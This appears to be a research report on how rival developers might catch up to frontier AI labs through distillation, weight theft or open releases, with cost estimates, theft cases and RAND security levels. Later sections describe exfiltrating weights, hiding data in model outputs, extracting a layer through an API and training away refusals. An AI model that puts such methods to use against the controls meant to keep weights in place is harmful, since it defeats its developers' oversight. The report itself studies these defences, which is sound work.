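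Its other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distills from its own larger models. Their speed suggests they have several times fewer parameters. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. Such votes are a doubtful measure of capability, since crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment also rated weak imitations highly. Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. OpenAI can also see its own models' token probabilities, so it can distill them better than an outsider can.

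*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) measures the saving in pretraining more directly. The researchers trained small models to match the token probabilities of Apertus-8B, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters. Training a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.8 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²² for two conventionally trained models with 1.7 billion. Across several such comparisons, the researchers estimate that distillation cut compute by a factor of between two and ten. The paper's FLOP figures are all about half what the usual formula gives, so the ratios still hold.

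This method needs the teacher's weights, so Claude's customers can't use it. The largest student had only 4 billion parameters. Epoch AI doubts that distillation works as well when the student is much smaller than its teacher, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities.

Overall, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation could make a developer's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. It expects much larger savings for a developer who wants only particular skills. This matters for a consolidation regime because a dangerous skill may be narrow. The White House memo of April 2026 says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this no longer consistently holds, and cited the cybersecurity skills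 of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. One strong skill doesn't amount to full performance, but it may be all that matters to a government worried about cyberattacks.

### Cheap fine-tuning on an expensive base model

A short calculation shows how distillation can look almost free. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the compute used in training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. About two of the six operations come from running the model and four from working out how to adjust it. A teacher writing examples only has to run, so it uses about 2 × N × D.

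DeepSeek trained its distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates averaged around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total. The usual figure for pretraining the Qwen2.5 family is 18 trillion tokens. The table converts FLOP into chip-hours by assuming that an H800 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second and that training achieves 25% of that. It also assumes that a chip-hour costs $2.

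| Step | Calculation | FLOP | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 million | $7.8 million |
| Fine-tuning it on R1's examples | 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 860 | $1,700 |

Pretraining took 4,500 times as much compute as one pass over R1's examples. The ratio would still be 750 if DeepSeek went over the examples three times and Alibaba pretrained the model on only 9 trillion tokens. Generating the examples with R1 would add about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP (2 × 37 billion active parameters × 4 billion tokens), plus the compute spent on answers that DeepSeek discarded. A customer of a closed model pays the provider to generate the examples and doesn't need its own chips for that step.

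But the distillation step, which takes little compute, works only on an already pretrained model. DeepSeek could use Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had pretrained and released it. Without an open release, an excluded developer would have to pretrain its own model, and a run the size of Qwen2.5's or V3's would exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers mostly replaces reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 101,000 chip-hours, over a hundred times as many as the fine-tuning in the table, although R1-Zero was a much larger model. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a smaller saving reported by Alibaba, where distilling large Qwen3 models into small ones took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Alibaba used its own models' output probabilities, so an outsider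 without access to them might save less.

Cutting DeepSeek's reinforcement learning costs a hundredfold would have saved only about $200,000, because most of its training cost was pretraining. Followers can probably save more now by copying a leader's results, because leaders spend more on reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, US developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

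### The price of a rival's outputs

Figures in Anthropic's February report allow a rough estimate of what a developer might pay for such outputs. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's traffic at 10 million exchanges or more and assumes 10,000 tokens for each, which makes 100 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks the average exchange was between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, which would make 130 to 325 billion tokens for the full 13 million exchanges.

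At prices typical of the larger commercial models, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, 100 billion tokens would cost $500,000 if Claude read all of them and $2.5 million if it wrote all of them. Most of the tokens in an agent's work are usually ones it reads, such as program files and earlier steps, so the cost would be nearer the lower figure. Even at Lambert's highest estimate, with Claude writing everything, the cost would be about $8 million. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research compute over a year, so the likely bill is less than 2% of that and the extreme case about 6%. MiniMax may also have paid less than the list price, since it bought access through resellers.

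For comparison, the Allen Institute fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert says ten times as many would be very reasonable. He thinks the amount Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But the two companies would have had to run experiments on their own chips to find out which answers help.

Lambert also points out that developers can get compute by buying a model's outputs. Export controls limit the supply of chips, so a Chinese developer may have more money than it can spend on them. When it pays to have Claude write or clean up its training data, the computation runs on Anthropic's chips. This can free a good deal of the developer's own capacity, since the Allen Institute used millions of chip-hours to make data for Olmo 3. Lambert thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of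 chips.

### The experiments a copier could skip

A copier could save much more if it could also avoid the leaders' experiments, which account for much of the research spending that Denain and Wu examined. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the training compute of the models each company released in a period starting one quarter later, because developers spend the money months before a release. They converted FLOP into dollars using assumptions like those in the table above, and varied those assumptions across 50,000 simulations.

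| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other research per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If a leader uses 10% of its research compute on final runs and the rest on experiments, a copier that skipped every experiment would need a tenth of the leader's compute. A copier that skipped half of them would still need 55%, which is less than a twofold saving. To make a large saving, the copier therefore has to know almost all of the experiments' results in advance.

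MiniMax's filing gives a rough idea of how much research compute a follower might save. MiniMax's share for final runs is 2.4 times OpenAI's, so it spent 2.4 times less on research compute for each dollar of final runs. That would be a moderate saving if copying explained the whole difference. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers the share to about 12% and the saving to only 1.3-fold. Denain and Wu regard this as the low end because they could not also exclude the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's figure also gives a 1.3-fold saving, and the true saving may be smaller because the filing leaves out the cost of research on Z.ai's own hardware.

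The comparison has other problems. OpenAI was pursuing more lines of research than either Chinese company, including some that may never lead to a product. Denain and Wu also measured spending, and chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the shares would be different if measured in FLOP. The filings also don't distinguish between what a company learned from a rival's outputs and what it learned by reading papers or hiring people.

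### From compute to months

Later estimates express the benefit in time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the most explicit one, from the US think tank IFP. IFP estimates that the top US developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it expects this to produce a lead of about 13 months. Based on evidence such as DeepSeek's distilled models, it estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average Chinese lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

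IFP's estimate can be converted back into compute by assuming that every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. A gain of 6.5 months is then worth two doublings, or a fourfold saving in compute, while a tenfold saving would be worth about 11 months. IFP's estimate therefore fits Epoch AI's guess that the saving is several-fold but less than tenfold. The two aren't independent, though, because both rely on DeepSeek's experiment with R1.

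IFP's result is also less certain than it looks, because distillation is only one possible reason why Chinese models are closer than the difference in compute would suggest. ChinaTalk lists others, including smuggled chips, published research, and training data that becomes cheaper a few months after US developers first buy it. If these matter, either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or the lead from compute alone should be longer than 13 months. ChinaTalk prefers the second explanation. It also estimates that the true US lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because US developers use their best models internally before selling them.

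Other estimates are similar in size but explained less fully. Hindustan Times quotes one by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. Tom's Hardware gives another in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Anthropic makes its own projection in *2028*.

| Estimate | Lag with distillation | Lag without it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | About 6.5 months | About 13 months | Other ways of catching up could explain part of the difference |
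| Khan, in Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | The article gives no calculation |
| Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months | About 9 months | Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips at the same time |
| Anthropic | At least several months | 12 to 24 months | Assumes that the US also closes the gaps in its chip controls |

How much time a developer saves by using less compute depends on whether it already has a suitable base model. In the worked example, pretraining the student would take 1,000 H800s more than five months, and one pass over R1's examples would take them less than an hour. A developer that already has a suitable base model doesn't have to wait those five months, only for the time it takes to collect outputs, do further reinforcement learning and test the result. If the new teacher is too capable for the old base model, the developer has to pretrain a bigger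 one, and distillation does little to shorten that. Moonshot built a bigger one for Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4.

A developer can also save time without distilling anything. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic had the chips and staff to act on the idea immediately. Epoch AI suggests that a poorer developer would need perhaps three months for a new training run, even if it understood the method on the day of release, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime.

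The lag also depends on how one measures it. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 reached a level that US models had reached about five months earlier, but projects from past trends that Moonshot will match Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model that spring, almost nine months after its release. A government that wants to know how long it has before a new capability spreads needs the second kind of figure, which is less certain because it depends on a forecast.

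### How far Chinese developers depend on distillation

People who train models on distilled data generally consider distillation less important than Anthropic and US officials do. Lambert wrote in February that he would not call it a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve after pretraining. His later *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that developers mainly use a rival's outputs in supervised fine-tuning, to get a model started on a new kind of reasoning. He thinks this helps most when a model moves into an unfamiliar field, such as the research physics problems on which US models are far ahead. Much work then remains, including more data generation, filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

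Lambert also doubts that developers make much use of the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argues that grading every attempt with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost too much and that model graders are unreliable. He thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have served as a teacher for Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's launch. That is enough time to collect outputs and fine-tune on them, but it leaves little time for the work Lambert describes.

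Beren, a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that cutting Chinese developers off from US models would not slow them much. In his view, distilled data gives a model a start, but the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A developer with no model to distill from could start by having its own model answer each question many times and fine-tuning it on the correct answers. It could also pay Chinese experts to write out their reasoning, much as US developers pay experts through data companies. He cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can manage without worked examples. Beren thinks the harder problem is building enough varied tasks that a model can't cheat on.

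Beren admits that distillation is much cheaper than hiring experts, and that the methods he suggests use more compute. He argues that Chinese developers could do without distillation, which leaves open how much time and money it saves them. Lambert goes further and claims that distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers some support for the trend toward more reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so the result is weak evidence of the right share at the frontier.

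A stage's share of compute is also a poor measure of how much the other stages matter. Raoof and colleagues' small model gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning until they had fine-tuned it on a teacher's records, so a few thousand dollars' worth of examples may determine whether a far more expensive stage works. A student that imitates a leader's latest model also benefits from the leader's reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore need to do more reinforcement learning themselves but also have more to gain from copying.

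Anthropic and the US agencies hold that Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation. Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier by getting around chip controls and distilling US models, though it also credits them with world-class talent. It cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that saves developers from building their own data pipelines. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of US models they distill. It worries that this will matter more once models themselves speed up AI research.

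The prices estimated above are another reason not to infer from the scale of the traffic that Chinese developers depend on US models. The outputs MiniMax bought probably cost under 2% of its yearly research compute budget, so even a modest improvement to its models would have justified buying them. To show heavy dependence, Anthropic or the agencies would need evidence that a Chinese model trained without US outputs is much worse, and that its developer could not close the gap in a reasonable time with its own reinforcement learning.

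Lambert and Beren would need to point to a developer that stays near the frontier without training on the outputs of other developers' models and without much more compute than its rivals. R1-Zero is an example only for early 2025 and for certain subjects, and only if DeepSeek described it accurately. Both also have some stake in the question, since Lambert builds open models with distilled data and Beren says Zyphra distills too.

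In July 2026, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models, which comes close to a direct test of how much time distillation saves. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, as well as his own argument that distillation would help ByteDance catch up but make it hard to overtake anyone. According to Hindustan Times, Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is some of the best evidence that distillation saves time, because ByteDance gave it up voluntarily and had no reason to exaggerate the setback. But Zhang gave no figure for how far the company had fallen behind, and he evidently expects it to do without distillation in the long run.

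## Weight theft: recorded cases and security assessments

An excluded developer that uses distillation must still find a base model and do much of its own reinforcement learning. Stolen weights would supply the results of both. But there is little public record of such thefts. Outsiders have twice published model weights that the developer meant to restrict, and in both cases the developer had already given copies to people outside the company. The best-documented prosecution for stealing AI secrets, of former Google engineer Linwei Ding, concerned the design of chips and data centers.

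### Two leaked models

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in The Verge. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people had already downloaded them for this to contain the leak.

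In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2. The leaked files were quantized, meaning they stored each weight in fewer bits to save space. At five bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 44 gigabytes, less than many video games.

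The research institute RAND (2024) cites both leaks as evidence that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. That description is generous, because OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked, and Miqu was still only approaching GPT-4's performance ten months later. Neither case shows anyone breaking into a developer's systems. Meta and Mistral had handed out copies, so the security of the weights depended on every recipient. A consolidation regime would have the same problem if its approved developers shared weights with customers or outside testers.

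### Stolen designs and a hidden recorder

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

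On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient.

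Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts.

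On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus, and on three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, as quoted in Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

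Unlike stolen weights, documents like these would help an excluded developer build and run a training cluster. They are a slow shortcut, because the developer would still have to make or buy the chips and then train a model. It is unclear whether anyone used them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but the convictions do not establish that the platform contained Google's secrets.

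In another case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco office, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. OpenAI dismissed him. The allegations concern conversations rather than model weights.

Conversations can still reveal methods worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, lists 44 kinds of attack that outsiders might use to obtain the methods behind AI models. Experts consulted for the study rated spying through people as highly feasible even for attackers with few resources. A method can be short enough to explain over lunch, and many people and documents may hold it at once, whereas weights are a single very large file that a company can keep in a few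 places. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of Ding's 2,000 pages would come to about 6 megabytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 160,000 times larger.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of protecting weights uses the terms of RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They then listed possible attacks in categories such as stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and the recruitment or coercion of staff. Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the report, counts 38 attacks in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. For each attack, the experts estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed.

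RAND calls these classes operational capacities and defines each by the people, time and money behind one operation. A system at a given security level (SL) would probably withstand operations in the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
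| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also stop criminals and amateurs. The last step, where the attacker's budget grows a hundredfold, is the hardest. State attackers also have advantages that money alone doesn't buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

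A server has to compute with a model's weights to answer customers, but almost nobody needs to read out the whole file. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends interfaces that let staff and programs use a model without being able to copy it. The top security levels are much more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe protecting methods at those levels with isolated and shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think companies may need a government's help with some of this. They expect protecting methods to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does, because so many employees need to know the methods.

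The numbers behind the levels are rough, because RAND averaged expert opinions, most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some disagreed strongly. The classes are also points on a continuum, so a company that stops a $1 million operation might fail against a $2 million one, although RAND's table lists nothing between $1 million and $10 million.

### What levels developers meet

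No leading developer has published an independent audit against all five levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker acknowledged that companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess. If it is right, a typical frontier developer could stop a lone professional hacker but could not count on stopping a foreign intelligence agency.

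In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, for its most capable model at the time. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and broad, untargeted state campaigns, but not states that target Anthropic specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. That is close to SL3, though weaker on insiders, and it was a promise by the company rather than an outsider's measurement of its security.

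Work on SL5, the highest level, is at an early stage. According to multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt. The post describes the companies' security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development. These goals conflict when a rival may be only months behind.

A security level achieved in 2024 may also offer less protection now. RAND defined attackers by their staff and budgets, but AI agents can increasingly do part of the staff's work. Mint reports that a Z.ai model carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations run by Irregular. If agents can replace some of the ten professionals in RAND's third class, more groups will be able to afford such an operation. Defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses first, and nobody has measured which side gains more.

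### Why the size of the file matters

Weights are unusually large for something worth stealing, and defenders can use this. A file of N weights at b bytes each takes

t = 8 × N × b / r

seconds to send at r bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit a second, a thief could send it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the thief could get out only one gigabyte a day, the same file would take 1,000 days.

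| File | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabytes a day | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LLaMA model, 130 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 1.3 days | 130 days |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, 758 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | 7.6 days | 2.1 years |
| One trillion weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| Kimi K3 at one byte per weight, 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 28 days | 7.7 years |

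Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers holding the weights. A cap could work even against a thief who had taken complete control of those servers, as long as simpler and better-protected equipment enforced it. It would also slow the theft, giving defenders more time to notice. Anthropic included early controls of this kind in its 2025 standard.

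A thief can shrink the file by quantizing it, as with Miqu. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would cut the 1,000 days to 500, usually with a modest loss of quality. A cap therefore has to be strict enough to allow for compression.

The bigger difficulty is that a company selling access to a model has to send out a lot of data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes a day. A cap on outgoing data has to allow that much, and a thief who could disguise the weights as customers' answers would need less than two days to send a terabyte. In practice a company spreads its traffic over many data centers, so a thief in one of them would control only part of it.

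*Verifying LLM Inference* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data. Because a language model draws each token at random, a thief could hide data in text that reads normally. If the server has to use a known sequence of random numbers, a separate trusted machine can rerun a sample of the answers and check whether the model would have written them. The match is never perfect, because chips round their calculations slightly differently, and a thief could still hide a little data in those differences. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hiding data and wrongly flagged fewer than one token in 10,000. That would slow a thief at least 200-fold, cutting the 600 gigabytes a day to 3, so that the terabyte would take 11 months.

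These results come from models far smaller than frontier models, and the second machine needs its own chips. Neither a cap nor verification would stop theft by an employee with a hard drive or a business partner with a legitimate copy. Both measures protect weights only on servers where the company has already blocked every other route for removing them.

### Reconstructing a model through its API

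A customer who sends requests to a model can also try to work out its weights from the replies. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this is possible for a small part of the model. The last layer of a language model turns an internal list of h numbers, x, into a score for each of the v tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × x,

where W is a table of v × h weights. However many prompts a customer sends, every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W. With enough lists, ordinary linear algebra therefore reveals h and then W itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

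Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two small, old OpenAI models for less than $20 and found that h was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost under $2,000. The method relied on information about token scores that the API exposed at the time. OpenAI and Google restricted that information after the researchers warned them.

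With a vocabulary of 100,000 and h of 8,192, the recovered layer would have 819 million weights, less than 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The calculation can't recover the earlier layers, because they mix their numbers in ways that simple linear algebra can't undo. A customer of a closed model can learn its width and copy its behavior through distillation, but can't extract the full model this way.

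### What stolen weights are worth

According to RAND, someone with a model's weights needs only its architecture and enough chips to run it. The architecture describes how the weights fit together, and a thief may be able to infer it from the file. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, a laboratory generating a billion tokens a day for private use would pay up to $5,000 a day. A public service producing a trillion tokens a day would pay up to $5 million a day and need far more chips.

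A developer that steals a model's weights avoids the owner's account bans, usage records and external filters, and can train away the model's tendency to refuse. If it is short of chips, it could use the model's full token probabilities to distill it into a smaller model that needs less compute to run. It could also continue reinforcement learning from where the owner stopped, which may be the most valuable use for a developer that wants to overtake the owner.

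The thief would still need its own training tasks, software and staff for that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, but the thief faces almost the same problem as before the theft when the owner's next model requires a new pretraining run.

The value of the copy also falls quickly, because matching the model from scratch takes less and less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate for 2012 to 2023 at which the compute required halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, the requirement would fall to about a seventeenth of its original level by the time a thief limited to one gigabyte a day had copied the whole terabyte.

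Open releases further reduce the value of stolen weights. Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA leaked, and anyone who had taken the older model could then download a better one. Open models are now perhaps 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so stealing the newest model gains a developer roughly that much time. A thief with lasting access to the servers would keep that advantage by taking each new model.

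This loss of value matters less if the stolen model has a dangerous skill. A model that can help plan a serious cyberattack can still do so after better models appear, although defenders may have fixed some of the weaknesses it can find. Stolen weights would also hold their value for longer under a consolidation regime that slowed progress and ended open releases.

### Rare thefts or undetected ones

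The list of cases may be short because weight theft is rare or because thefts go undetected. If theft is rare, companies may be protecting their models well enough, or spies may have easier ways to get what they want. The two leaks do little to settle the question, since they became known only because the leakers published the files, and an intelligence agency would keep its copy secret.

The lack of recorded cases is stronger evidence against theft if thefts are likely to become public. If five thefts had taken place and each had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. With a 20% chance each, it would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 20% assumption may well be closer to the truth, because a theft becomes public only if the company detects it and someone then discloses it.

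There is some evidence that both detection and disclosure can fail. Ding uploaded documents for about a year, and he was still a Google employee more than seven months after he stopped. Prosecutors say he had an intern use his identity card to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. At OpenAI, the problem was disclosure. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology. According to The New York Times' *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff that April but did not tell the FBI, and the public learned of the breach more than a year later.

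The behavior of Chinese developers supports the first reading. Anthropic says several of them went to great trouble to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, which a developer with Claude's weights could read in full by running the model itself. If the allegation is accurate, those developers almost certainly didn't have the weights of the models they were querying. Most leading Chinese models are also openly released, so Anthropic and OpenAI can compare the weights with their own. A copied model would probably show obvious similarities even after further training, and neither company has reported finding any.

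This makes it unlikely that a well-known Chinese developer has built its main models on stolen American weights. It is much weaker evidence against theft by intelligence agencies, which might use a stolen model only for their own work and never pass it to a company whose products would reveal the theft.

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about the security of their model weights, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They asked whether each company believed it could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to them, and whether it had a policy of telling the government about a suspected theft. They requested answers by 26 May.

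At the end of September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. He also asked what they were doing to prevent it. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, quotes him as warning that such a theft could wipe out the US lead over China with one click. That exaggerates, because the thief would still lack the chips and staff to produce the next model. But he was right to ask about attempts as well as successes, because many failed attempts would suggest that attackers are interested and that some may have succeeded. Even complete answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed. None of the companies immediately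 responded to Reuters.

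## What developers have built on openly released weights

Open releases are the best available test of how much a strong model's weights help an outsider, because developers who download the weights often publish what they do with them. An intelligence agency that steals weights is unlikely to do so. How close open weights bring an outsider to the frontier depends first on how old the newest open model is.

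### How far open models trail the frontier

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulations that resample the benchmark results. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months.

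Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter version works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind at release. The lag then grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Without one, it would have been over six months by 28 May.

Epoch AI also measured the lag of Chinese models, which trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and was longest before any Chinese model passed GPT-4. Epoch AI had put the average lag of open models at only three months for almost the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open. The methods probably explain much of the difference, because the Chinese comparison treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. Open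 models also include American ones such as Meta's Llama, which were ahead of the Chinese models for part of that time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, measured open models' lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model with enough hacking skill may still stall if it loses track of a long job.

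| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model and best model overall | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US model | 7 months on average |
| AISI, models from 2026 | Open and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open and closed models on hacking tasks | 6 to 10 months |
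| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own V4 and leading closed models on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |

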